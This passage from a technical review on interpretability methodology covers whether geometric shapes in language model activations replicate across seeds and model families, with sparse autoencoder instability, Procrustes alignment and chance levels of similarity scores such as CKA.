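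Two newer suites offer more variety or larger models. *DataDecide* (2025) covers 25 training corpora and 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds even for the largest. An analyst can therefore test whether a shape changes more with the training corpus than with the seed alone. The Delphi models, from the open Marin project, have three seeds at each of eleven sizes from 447 million to 9.7 billion parameters. They are the largest models with multiple seeds in the inventory that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compiled. The larger Delphi models were also trained on far more tokens, up to 160 billion compared with about 1 billion at the low end, so a difference between sizes may be due to the amount of training.

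Seeds may matter less in larger models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that in Delphi, the disagreement between next-token predictions across seeds roughly halved from the smallest model size to the largest. Smith, Reddy and Schwab, in *Universality of LLM mechanisms across scale and diversity*, trained variants of a 1.7-billion-parameter model that differed in starting weights, data order or subset of the data, and found that their output distributions became more similar during training. Both results concern predictions. Neither study tested whether the shapes of representations behave the same way, though it would be reasonable to expect that they do.

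No developer is known to have released retrained copies of a frontier model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues had to pair different releases for models above 9.7 billion parameters, and their largest pair, DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1, shares its early training. Larger sets of retrained copies exist privately, such as the ten copies of Llama 2 7B that van der Wal and colleagues mention. Cost also limits researchers who train their own models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) bases its main results on single runs for this reason. When the team trained two more seeds of one 3-billion-parameter model, the effect of their method on a grammar benchmark ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

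### When the tool has a seed of its own

Sparse autoencoders also start from random weights, so two trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two sparse autoencoders, differing only in their starting weights, on the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 dictionary features, and both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

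Each feature in an autoencoder has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which writes it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of features met this standard. The figure was 30% for two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on the same activations from Llama 3 8B. The share of unmatched features fell only slowly as they added seeds. With nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

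These percentages depend on the autoencoder's design and training. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also lower for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input than for those that use an older penalty on total feature strength. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used the older penalty and smaller dictionaries, had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

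A common seed can also hide this instability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, started from the same random seed. Another group had used that collection to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, and Paulo and Belrose think the group's good results probably depended on the shared seed.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. They took one as a reference and counted, for each of its features, how many of the other 95 contained a decoder vector with a similarity of at least 0.7. That count divided by 95 estimates the probability that the feature reappears in a new autoencoder. The average was about 0.75, and most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. This average isn't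 comparable with the 30% for Llama, because Gerasimov and colleagues ignored the encoder vectors and used a much smaller dictionary. Although the features that almost never reappeared were individually unstable, the subspace they occupied in one seed also described the unstable features from other seeds well.

A small example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose that one autoencoder has three features along the axes of a three-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another has

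$$\tfrac{1}{3}(2, 2, -1), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(2, -1, 2), \qquad \tfrac{1}{3}(-1, 2, 2).$$

These are also perpendicular unit vectors, and they span the same space. But the highest cosine similarity between any feature in the first set and any in the second is 2/3, which is below the 0.7 cut-off, so the count of shared features is zero even though the subspaces match perfectly. If the activations clearly lie along certain axes, training should find those axes whatever the seed. If no axes stand out, as might happen when activations are spread evenly around a circle, each seed can produce different features. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with known low-dimensional features and found that the autoencoders recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

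The unstable features also mattered less. Removing some of the stable features damaged GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. This suggests that most of an autoencoder's useful content isn't due to luck. It is weaker evidence that a particular shape will replicate, because the subspaces involved are very large. By the team's measure of effective dimension, the unstable features took up about 60% of the available dimensions. A random direction projected onto a subspace that size keeps 60% of its squared length on average, so two such subspaces will overlap a good deal by chance. Whether new seeds recover a two-dimensional plane, such as the one for weekdays, has to be tested separately.

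For a circle, then, a replication should compare the plane spanned by a group of similar dictionary features, such as the group in which Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring. It makes little sense to ask whether the same features return.

The analyst also needs to know how much disagreement the tool produces by itself. One way is to train several autoencoders on each model and compare two averages: the overlap between autoencoders on the same model, and the overlap between autoencoders on different models. If two autoencoders on a single Pythia 160M share 42% of their features, then 42% between two retrained copies is no sign that the copies differ. (The comparison between models works only after the analyst has aligned their spaces, which also affects how well an autoencoder transfers from one to the other.)

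Simpler tools avoid part of this problem. Exact PCA has no seed, and neither does a linear probe solved in closed form, although the held-out items are usually chosen at random. A probe trained by gradient descent does have a seed, which can distort a curve of probe scores across the model's checkpoints.

### How many independent runs there are

Counting models by name can overstate the evidence, because models with different names can have nearly identical weights. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues excluded one pair of Pythia releases for this reason, although the two were nominally trained on different versions of the same corpus. Finding a ring in both would not have been an independent replication.

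More often, models share part of their history. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small models in several runs that shared the early part of training and then continued with the data in different orders. The later the runs branched, the less their predictions differed, and this loss of diversity followed a simple power law. Fine-tuned models are an extreme case of late branching. Ahtesham and Zhong trained a classifier on one model's activations to recognise types of change in a sentence's meaning, such as an added negation or a different quantity. When they applied it without retraining to fine-tuned and distilled variants of the same model, its accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of the original in all seven families. So if a shape appears in a base model, finding it again in a distilled variant adds very little evidence.

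Models that share no weights may still have learned from the same text. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz found that Pythia and Mamba place tokens among similar neighbours, although Pythia's activations are concentrated along one dominant direction and Mamba's are spread much more evenly. This is good evidence that the neighbourhoods don't depend on attention, but they may still depend on the training text, because both models learned from the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents, and use the same tokenizer. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz cite work identifying overlap in training data as one of the main causes of similarity between models.

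Most developers' corpora overlap in this way. Even *DataDecide*'s 25 corpora are not all independent, because three of their sources, C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb, are filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Many recent models are also trained on text generated by other models, and developers don't always disclose which models they used.

Statisticians have a rough formula for the cost of such dependence. If $n$ results all have correlation $\rho$ with one another, they carry about as much information as

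$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten model families with a correlation of 0.5 would be worth fewer than two. Nobody knows the right value of $\rho$ for geometric findings, and it surely differs from one finding to the next, but it would have to be very small for ten families to count as anything like ten.

Seeds of a single recipe are the one case in which independence is a reasonable assumption, so there we can do proper arithmetic. Suppose that a shape appears in a fraction $p$ of all possible runs of the recipe. The chance that nine new runs all show it is $p^9$. If $p$ were low, nine successes would be a surprise, and the usual convention is to reject any $p$ that makes the result less than 5% likely. The smallest value that survives is

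$$p = 0.05^{1/9} \approx 0.72.$$

So a shape found in nine out of nine runs could still be missing from more than a quarter of all runs. This figure comes from the one-sided 95% lower bound on the share of runs that have the shape, which the table also gives for other results.

| New runs that show the shape | Lower bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% |
| 8 of 9 | 57% |
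| 9 of 9 | 72% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

*DataDecide* and Delphi offer only three seeds for a given model, which is too few even to show that a shape appears in most runs. An analyst could pool the 33 Delphi models, but only by assuming that size makes no difference, which is often what the analyst wants to test. Small samples can also lead an analyst to reject true claims. A shape that appears in 90% of runs would fail the "eight of nine" rule about 23% of the time.

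The original run, where the analyst noticed the ring, can't be one of the nine. Pairs of runs don't count as separate evidence either. Ten runs make 45 pairs, but one odd run affects nine of them, so any estimate of uncertainty should resample whole runs rather than pairs. Similarly, using 50 sentences per weekday makes the estimate of each model's ring more precise but doesn't increase the number of models. Adding seeds also doesn't extend the claim beyond the training recipe they share. If 59 of 59 Pythia runs have the ring, we know a great deal about Pythia, but not whether other model families have it.

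### Looking for a closed model's curve in open ones

Sometimes the original run isn't available. In 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that one of the company's closed models represents the number of characters since the last line break as a position along a curve, which helps determine when it starts a new line. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), from T-Tech, where Gerasimov and colleagues work, describes a search for the same curve in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

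The T-Tech researchers took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped them into lines of up to 150 characters, and labelled every token with the number of characters since the last break. Tokenizers treat line breaks differently, so the researchers counted any token containing one as a line break. They then measured how often each model predicted a break in the right place, fitted a linear probe for the character count at every layer, and ran PCA on the average activation at each count.

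The count was easy to read in most of the models. The best layer gave an $R^2$ of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B, 0.85 in Qwen3-8B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. Outside GPT-2, three principal components captured at least 94% of the variation between the averages, and the models with readable counts had smooth curves with the positions in order. The signal's location differed from the original result, in which it peaked in very early layers. In the open models, the best layer was never one of the first two and was usually between the third and the sixth. The helix tended to be clearest in the first three components alone. The next three, which the original analysis also used, were less consistent.

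By the standards of the last section, this is a fair replication of readability and order in new families. The evidence for the helix is weaker. T-Tech measured how far the curve turns at each step in the plane of the first two components, and reported averages of 1.76 to 1.94 degrees in four models. But the formula for PCA of a random walk, from the first section, gives an open curve that sweeps through 270 degrees if both components have the same scale, or 1.8 degrees per step over 150 positions. A path with no counting in it could therefore produce much of this rotation. T-Tech reported no control with random weights, which would have helped to show whether the rotation comes from counting.

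The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and flipping one component reverses the direction of the curve. T-Tech therefore also erred in treating the curve's direction, anticlockwise in Llama and Qwen and clockwise in Gemma and GPT-2, as a difference between the models. The fitted period of about 155 in the three stronger models is close to the line length of 150 that T-Tech chose. Repeating the analysis with lines of 80 characters would show whether the period is a property of the models or a result of the chosen line length.

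The results also do not establish that the models use the count. Pythia-160m had a higher $R^2$ than Pythia-410m (0.74 against 0.72), but it placed 36% of line breaks correctly, while Pythia-410m placed 64% correctly. T-Tech made no interventions, so the curve's role in the open models is unknown.

T-Tech described the jump between those two Pythia models as a sharp transition. It attributed GPT-2's failure mainly to its training data, since GPT-2 XL placed only 20% of breaks correctly despite being much larger than Pythia-410m. That is plausible, but GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in tokenizer and in how they encode a token's position, and either difference could contribute to the result. The evidence for the jump is one run at each size. PolyPythias has ten runs at each size, so anyone with a single graphics card could check whether the jump appears with other seeds.

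## Aligning two models' spaces before comparing shapes

The T-Tech researchers ran a new PCA in every model, so they never had to express two models' activations in the same coordinates. Transferring a weekday plane, a probe or a steering vector from one model to another does require this. Suppose the 17th number in each activation is high for weekdays in one Pythia run. In a run with a different seed, the 17th number starts from different random weights, and almost nothing in training ties it to the 17th number of the first run, because rotating the residual stream doesn't change a model's behaviour. The second run may represent weekdays just as clearly, but along a direction that mixes hundreds of its coordinates.

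### Comparisons that need no alignment

Put the activations for $n$ words in the rows of a matrix $X$, with one column per coordinate. The Gram matrix $XX^\top$ lists the inner product of every pair of rows, and every length, angle and distance among the points follows from it. A rotation $R$ leaves it unchanged:

$$(XR)(XR)^\top = XRR^\top X^\top = XX^\top.$$

The Gram matrix for the weekdays has seven rows and seven columns whether the model's representations have 768 or 4,096 dimensions. An analyst can compare the order of the days, the loop they form and their 21 pairwise distances across models without aligning the models' spaces first. Similarity scores such as CKA also use Gram matrices.

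But a table of distances doesn't show which direction in the second model corresponds to a given direction in the first. Matching directions requires an explicit map, and a rotation is the cautious choice because it preserves shape.

### Fitting a rotation

Let $X$ hold the first model's activations and $Y$ the second model's, with the same words in the same rows and each model's mean subtracted. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find

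$$\min_R \|X - YR\|_F \quad \text{subject to } R^\top R = I,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Expanding the square gives

$$\|X - YR\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R^\top Y^\top X),$$

and only the last term depends on $R$. The singular value decomposition writes $Y^\top X$ as $U\Sigma V^\top$, which is a rotation, a stretch by the amounts $\sigma_i$ on the diagonal of $\Sigma$, and another rotation. The trace then equals $\sum_i \sigma_i z_{ii}$, where $Z = V^\top R^\top U$ is itself a rotation, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity, which gives

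$$R = UV^\top.$$

The solution keeps the two rotations and discards the stretch. A direction $v$ in the first model corresponds to $Rv$ in the second. $R$ may include a reflection, which is not a problem when the shape is a ring. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses the same solution to bring a model's activations for sentences in other languages as close as possible to its activations for English sentences.

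If one model is wider than the other, the analyst can add columns of zeros to the narrower one, which preserves every distance, or reduce both to a common width with PCA. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) used PCA on five small models, including Mamba, from different developers. They rotated each model's points towards the average of all five, so that no model served as the reference. To test the alignment, they took a held-out text's point from one model and checked whether the nearest of another model's 32 held-out points belonged to the same text. At the last layer it did 91% and 93% of the time on two sets of texts, compared with 82% and 85% for unrestricted linear maps between pairs of models and 3% by chance. In the middle layers linear maps did better, at 56% to 67% compared with 26% to 40% for rotations.

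PCA can cause problems too. Gabriel and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off above 200 dimensions and at first attributed this to the models, then realised that 128 training texts can span at most 127 dimensions after centring. Running PCA on all the texts, rather than only the training texts, also made their accuracy slightly too high. PCA discards directions that vary little among the words used for fitting, which could include the weekday plane, so it makes sense to check how much of the spread between the days remains after PCA.

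### Principal angles and canonical correlations

Once two models share coordinates, principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are. For two planes, the first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one and any direction in the other. The second is the angle between the remaining directions, each perpendicular to the first direction in its own plane. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two planes, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $A^\top B$. Both angles are zero for identical planes. For two random planes in 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosines average 2/4,096, so both angles are close to 90°.

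These angles can also be measured without a rotation. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) uses a space with one axis per word instead of one per coordinate. Any two models that process the same words share that space.

When the data are centred, the cosines of the principal angles in this word space are called canonical correlations. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of the first model's coordinates and a weighted sum of the second's that correlate as strongly as possible across the words, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. SVCCA, the score that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used on recurrent networks, applies PCA to each model's representations before running CCA.

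CCA allows any weights, so it can stretch and shear a space as well as rotate it, which makes it easy to overfit. Like a linear probe, it can fit seven points in general position perfectly, so every canonical correlation for the seven days of the week is 1. Even 1,000 words are too few for models with 512-dimensional representations. After centring, each model's coordinates span 512 of the 999 available dimensions, so the two subspaces share at least 25 dimensions, and CCA would find 25 perfect correlations even in pure noise.

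### Why seven points will match any other seven

A rotation has much less freedom than CCA, but seven points are too few to test either. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096. Seven unrelated vectors are therefore nearly perpendicular. If they also have similar lengths, all 21 distances between them are almost equal, and the points nearly form a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional relative of an equilateral triangle. Any two regular simplices of the same size match after a rotation or reflection, however their corners are labeled, because all the corners are alike.

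The best rotation between two sets of seven random unit vectors in 4,096 dimensions leaves less than 0.1% of the squared length unexplained. The best rotation would fit equally well if the analyst had mistakenly listed the second model's days of the week in alphabetical order.

The same fit can create a ring. For each of the 360 possible orders of the days, there is a plane in which the corners of a simplex form a regular heptagon in that order. Suppose the first model has a real weekday ring and the second has seven unrelated vectors. A rotation fitted on the weekdays will turn the second model's calendar-order plane towards the first model's ring, and a plot will show the days in a ring, in calendar order, for both models. Real weekday activations are not unrelated vectors, but a fit on seven points can't distinguish a real ring from unrelated vectors.

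The remedy is to fit the rotation on other words and test it on the weekdays. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) give a good example of this approach in *Double Trouble*. They trained 40 language models of 310 million parameters, some on English alone and some on English plus one of eight other languages. They fitted each rotation on 3,000 common English words, then measured where 1,000 other concepts fell along 50 contrasts, such as red versus white. From each result they subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual models differed from the English-only ones by more than this average, although it came from only three pairs of seeds. Fitting and testing the rotation on the same words could have hidden much of this difference.

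The words used for fitting must also resemble the test words. A fit on $n$ centred words determines the rotation only within the subspace they span, which has at most $n-1$ dimensions. Gabriel and colleagues found that a shared space fitted on ordinary prose gave 90% accuracy on commands and lists but only 30% on mathematical expressions (chance was 10%). To map a number helix from one model to another, an analyst should therefore include numbers in the fit, but not the ones used for the test.

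### One rotation between two seeds

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, the independent researcher Jordan McCann asked how much of the difference between seeds is just a rotation. The experiments used a two-layer transformer with 104,000 parameters, trained to track nested brackets, and nine of the retrained Pythia-70m models. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on one seed's activations, ran it on another seed's, and scored the reconstructions by explained variance. This works like $R^2$ and is negative when a reconstruction is worse than predicting the average activation.

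In the small model, the scores between seeds were negative everywhere after the input. Between Pythia seeds, they ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and were negative in the deeper layers. McCann then fitted one Procrustes rotation for each pair of seeds at each layer and applied it to the activations before running the autoencoder. This raised the scores to within 0.025 of the autoencoder's score on its own seed in the small model, and to between 0.85 and 0.99 in Pythia. The main set of small models shared fixed input and output weights, but five more that shared nothing gave almost the same result.

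The rotations also looked random. For any rotation,

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

and the trace of a uniformly random rotation is close to zero, so its distance from the identity is close to $\sqrt{2d}$. For Pythia-70m, with $d = 512$, that is 32. The measured average was 31.99. The eigenvalues of the rotations, which lie on a circle, were spread around it as they would be for random rotations.

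This is weaker evidence of randomness than it looks. A map that only relabels the coordinates in one long cycle, so that direction 17 in one run becomes direction 18 in the other, and so on, would also have zero trace and eigenvalues evenly spaced around the circle, even though every axis would have an exact counterpart. McCann checked for relabelling, and the closest one was only about 7% nearer to $R$ than the identity was, which is what a random matrix would give. That is better evidence than the reported p-value of 1.000, because the test behind the p-value assumes independent values, and the eigenvalues of a single rotation tend to be spread more evenly than independent values would be.

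Another result is hard to reconcile with random rotations. McCann trained separate autoencoders on the different seeds and compared their decoder vectors without rotating anything. At least 98% of features in the middle and later layers of the small model had a counterpart with a cosine above 0.5, and in most layers of Pythia the best matches averaged 0.91 to 0.93. McCann reasonably concludes that matching decoder vectors doesn't show that a dictionary will work on another model. But if the two spaces differed by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 candidates in 512 dimensions should have a cosine below 0.2. McCann doesn't explain this, but the autoencoders may all have started from the same random weights and their decoder vectors may have changed little in training. A shared seed may have similarly inflated the similarity in comparisons using Gemma Scope.

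Explained variance is also a lenient measure. In the small model, the autoencoder scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. A high score after rotation therefore shows that the main directions of variation line up, but is weaker evidence that individual features do. McCann tested individual features by checking whether each was active on the same inputs in both seeds. In Pythia, the average correlation rose from below 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44 after rotation, and even at the best layer only about half the features had correlations above 0.5.

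So a rotation accounts for much of the difference between seeds, but it could still miss a particular shape. At a score of 0.85, the reconstruction loses 15% of the variance, and a weekday plane may account for far less than that. In a later post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann lists untested cases, including models above 10 billion parameters and steering vectors after rotation. The steering experiments on Pythia used unrotated vectors, which changed the other seeds' outputs more than those of the seed they came from.

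### Preferred axes and outlier coordinates

More direct tests suggest that the axes are not completely arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) matched each coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's space, which should make no difference if the axes are arbitrary. Across 12 pairs of models, the average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and it fell in every pair. For two Pythia-160M seeds, it started at 0.30 and fell by a similar amount. In Pythia models, the original axes' advantage over randomly rotated ones was close to zero before training and grew during training. However, the best rotation the team found did far better than the original axes. Direction 17 therefore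 has a faint counterpart in other runs, but the match is much too weak to skip the alignment.

The likely cause is Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately, so its effect depends on the choice of axes. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) links such optimisers to outlier coordinates, whose values are far larger than the rest. The outliers almost disappeared when the optimiser did its scaling in a rotated set of axes. *S2D* (2026) reviews this and related evidence and concludes that the extreme values are mostly by-products of optimisation.

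*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that every trained transformer examined so far has a few coordinates with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, concentrated at a single token position. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) instead found them at every token in Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, so dropping the first token may not remove them all.

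These coordinates can ruin a Procrustes fit. The fit minimises squared error, so a coordinate 100 times larger than the others counts 10,000 times as much. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama 3 8B. In layers with such large values, one or two principal components can hold 50% to 90% of the variance. A rotation fitted there may align those components and little else. This may partly explain why rotations did so badly in the middle layers that Gabriel and colleagues studied, where two components held at least 98% of the variance in all four transformers.

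### Transfer between sizes, families and languages

After models that differ only in random seed, models from the same family are the easiest to compare. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) computed the cosines between 20,000 token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before a model's first layer, and compared them across models. The cosines agreed closely across sizes of GPT-2. They also agreed closely across Llama 3 models, but for the larger ones, which have separate vectors for reading and predicting tokens, only the prediction vectors matched. Agreement between sizes of Gemma 2 was low.

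Lee and colleagues then fitted a linear map between the prediction vectors of two models and used it to transfer steering vectors between them. Vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 mostly had much the same effect on the 8B version as its own vectors did. This is a demanding test, because the map was fitted to token vectors but the steering was applied in the hidden layers. However, the map was a least-squares fit, which can stretch the space, and each experiment used models from the same family. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) had already transferred a steering method from GPT-2 to GPT-J, another developer's model, using a linear map between word embeddings. Those two models use the same tokenizer, so their words are easy to pair.

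In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared 19 language models, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo. They fitted a rotation for each pair of models on some inputs and tested it on others. The step from one concept to another, such as from cat to dog, pointed in nearly the same direction in both models, with an average cosine of 0.91. Networks with random weights scored close to zero. The positions of the concepts agreed much less, at 0.36, when the team did not subtract each model's mean. The mean does not affect the steps because it cancels when one position is subtracted from another. An analyst who forgets to centre the data could therefore mistake an offset for a difference in geometry.

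Shang and colleagues call their alignment rigid, but they whitened the data before rotating it, rescaling every principal component to the same variance. Whitening followed by a rotation is as flexible as CCA and can turn an ellipse into a circle. Their result is therefore good evidence that models share directions, but weaker evidence that they share distances.

Hu and colleagues compared models without fitting a map between their spaces. They studied 23 models from six families and measured how a word's activation moves when the prompt changes, for example from a neutral phrase to one about the word's sensory properties. To predict the movement of a held-out word in Llama 3.1 8B, they took a weighted average of the movements of other words in Llama. Each weight depended on how similarly the two words moved in Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions clearly beat versions with shuffled weights or random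 vectors, which scored near zero, and the same method worked for a Ministral and a Gemma model. Because the method transfers only similarities, the models don't need matching widths or axes. However, the prediction experiment used only one source model, so it covered few of the possible pairings among the six families.

The strictest separation of training data comes from Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*. They used the Goldfish models, small transformers each trained on text in a single language. For 36 pairs of languages, they fitted maps on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested them on about 1,000 more. A rotation retrieved the right translation 88.7% of the time, compared with 81.4% for a map that could also stretch and shift the space and 80.9% for a small neural network. Both of the freer maps left much less squared error than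 the rotation did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that they reduce the error by distorting angles, which retrieval depends on.

They also tested whether a model could use the rotated activations. They ran the English model on a question about one country's capital, rotated its activations at the country's name, and patched them into the German model while it processed a question about a different country. In 85% of cases, the German model gave a higher probability to the capital of the patched-in country. Patching in the German model's own activations did so 98% of the time, and random vectors did so about half the time. The team fitted the rotation on whole sentences and did not fit it further for this task, so overfitting is unlikely to explain the result. But a higher probability is weaker evidence than a changed answer, and the team chose the starting layer for each language partly by how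 well the rotation worked there. All the rotations were between models of one design, and the team reported only similarity scores for models from different research groups.

### The steps in order

To compare a weekday ring in two models, an analyst would run the same sentences through both and record activations for the seven days and about 3,000 other common words, excluding plurals and abbreviations of the days. The alignment then takes five steps.

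1. **Centre.** Subtract each model's mean over the common words from all of its activations, including those for the weekdays.
2. **Scale.** Remove outlier tokens or coordinates by a rule fixed in advance and bring the models to a common width. Then divide each model's activations by a single number, so that the common words have the same total squared length in both. Scaling every coordinate separately would change the shape.
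3. **Fit.** Solve the Procrustes problem on 80% of the common words.
4. **Hold out.** Test the rotation on the other 20% first, because if it fails on ordinary words, a failure on weekdays means little. Then carry the first model's weekday plane across, check the order of the second model's days in it, and measure its principal angles to the plane that PCA finds in the second model alone. If the second model has a ring in some other plane, the shape has recurred, but a tool built on the first ring won't transfer through this map.
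5. **Compare with a shuffled fit.** Shuffle which word goes with which in the fitting set, fit again, and repeat the weekday test. The shuffled fit has exactly as much freedom as the real one, so a match counts only if the real fit does clearly better.

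## Working out how much similarity chance alone produces

A shuffled fit measures how well two models match when their words are paired at random. Every comparison needs a baseline like this, because a match means little if unrelated models would often match just as well. For the order of a few points on a ring, counting the possible orders gives the baseline.

### How many orders, and how many looks

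The seven days have 360 possible orders around a circle, so a plane chosen in advance will rarely show calendar order by luck. An analyst who doesn't know where to look gets many more chances. Suppose the model has 32 layers, and at each layer the analyst plots all ten pairs of the first five principal components. That makes 320 looks, and if they were independent, the chance of at least one lucky ring would be

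$$1 - \left(\tfrac{359}{360}\right)^{320} \approx 0.59.$$

An analyst who searched a second model the same way would then appear to replicate the ring 59% of the time. Chance alone would produce a ring in both models about 35% of the time, compared with once in 130,000 if the analyst had fixed the planes beforehand.

Real looks are not independent, because neighbouring layers hold much of the same content and two planes at one layer can share a component. The analyst can account for this by listing the order of the days in each of the 320 planes and counting the different orders. If there are 90, randomly relabelling the days would put the calendar order among them 90 times in 360, so the chance of a lucky ring is 25%. The chance falls below 5% only if the planes show 17 or fewer different orders. Because of the dependence, a ring that arises by chance at one layer will often appear at the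 next few, which can be mistaken for confirmation.

Months are a much better test than weekdays because twelve items have 11!/2 circular orders, about 20 million. The same 320 looks would produce the calendar order by chance in at most about one in 62,000 searches. With weekdays, the practical remedy is to search one model and then test a new one with the layer and plane already fixed.

### Similarity scores and their chance levels

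Researchers who compare whole models usually reduce the comparison to a single number. The most common is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two models' activations for the same $n$ inputs, with each column's mean subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

CKA is 1 when the two Gram matrices match up to an overall scale.

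Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where nobody can pair one person's neurons with another's. In *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations*, Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024) explain that researchers usually measure how different the responses to each pair of inputs are within each of two brains or models, then compare the two tables of differences. The usual score is the rank correlation between the tables.

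Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the ranking of distances. For each input, the analyst lists its $k$ nearest neighbours in each model and records the fraction of the $k$ that appear in both lists. The score is this fraction averaged over all inputs.

Raw CKA has a surprisingly high chance level. Suppose every entry of $X$ and $Y$ is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and both models have width $d$. Leave out the centring step for simplicity. Each of the $d^2$ entries of $X^\top Y$ is a sum of $n$ unrelated products, so its square averages $n$, and the numerator averages $nd^2$. In $X^\top X$, the $d$ diagonal entries are sums of $n$ squares, and their own squares average $n^2 + 2n$. The other $d(d-1)$ entries behave like those of $X^\top Y$. The total is

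$$d(n^2+2n) + d(d-1)n = nd(n+d+1),$$

and dividing the numerator by this gives

$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{n+d+1}.$$

With centring, the CKA expected by chance is $d/(n+d)$ for $n$ inputs and width $d$, which is practically the same as without centring. With 1,000 inputs and a width of 4,096, two sets of pure noise have a CKA of 0.80. At GPT-2 small's width of 768, the figure is 0.43, so wider models look more alike even when they have nothing in common. Reducing the chance level to 0.05 at a width of 4,096 would take about 78,000 inputs.

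Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give its exact value for any data when the pairing of inputs is random:

$$\frac{\sqrt{P_X P_Y}}{n-1}, \qquad P = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. $P$ is the effective number of dimensions. It equals 10 if the variance is spread evenly over ten directions and is close to 1 if one direction dominates. A layer with a few huge outlier coordinates therefore has a very low chance level. There is also a debiased version of CKA, which averages exactly zero under random pairing.

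For neighbour overlap, each input's list of $k$ nearest neighbours in one model is effectively a random choice from the other $n-1$ inputs. Two such lists share $k^2/(n-1)$ inputs on average, so the chance level, as a fraction of $k$, is $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the representations' width. The table gives the chance levels for unrelated noise.

| Score | 1,000 inputs, width 4,096 | Seven weekdays, width 4,096 |
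|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.80 | 0.998 |
| Debiased CKA | 0, give or take 0.001 | 0, give or take 0.27 |
| RSA | 0 | 0, with wide scatter |
| Neighbour overlap | 0.01 with $k = 10$ | 0.33 with $k = 2$ |

The 0.998 is the trap from fitting rotations to seven points in another form. Nobody should report a raw CKA for weekdays.

### The Platonic hypothesis and the shuffling test

Chance levels became central to a dispute about whether all capable models are becoming more alike. The dispute began in 2024, when Huh, Cheung and colleagues argued in *Position: The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that vision models and language models measure the distances between datapoints in increasingly similar ways as they get larger. They proposed that the models are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis is right, two large models should normally have the same geometry.

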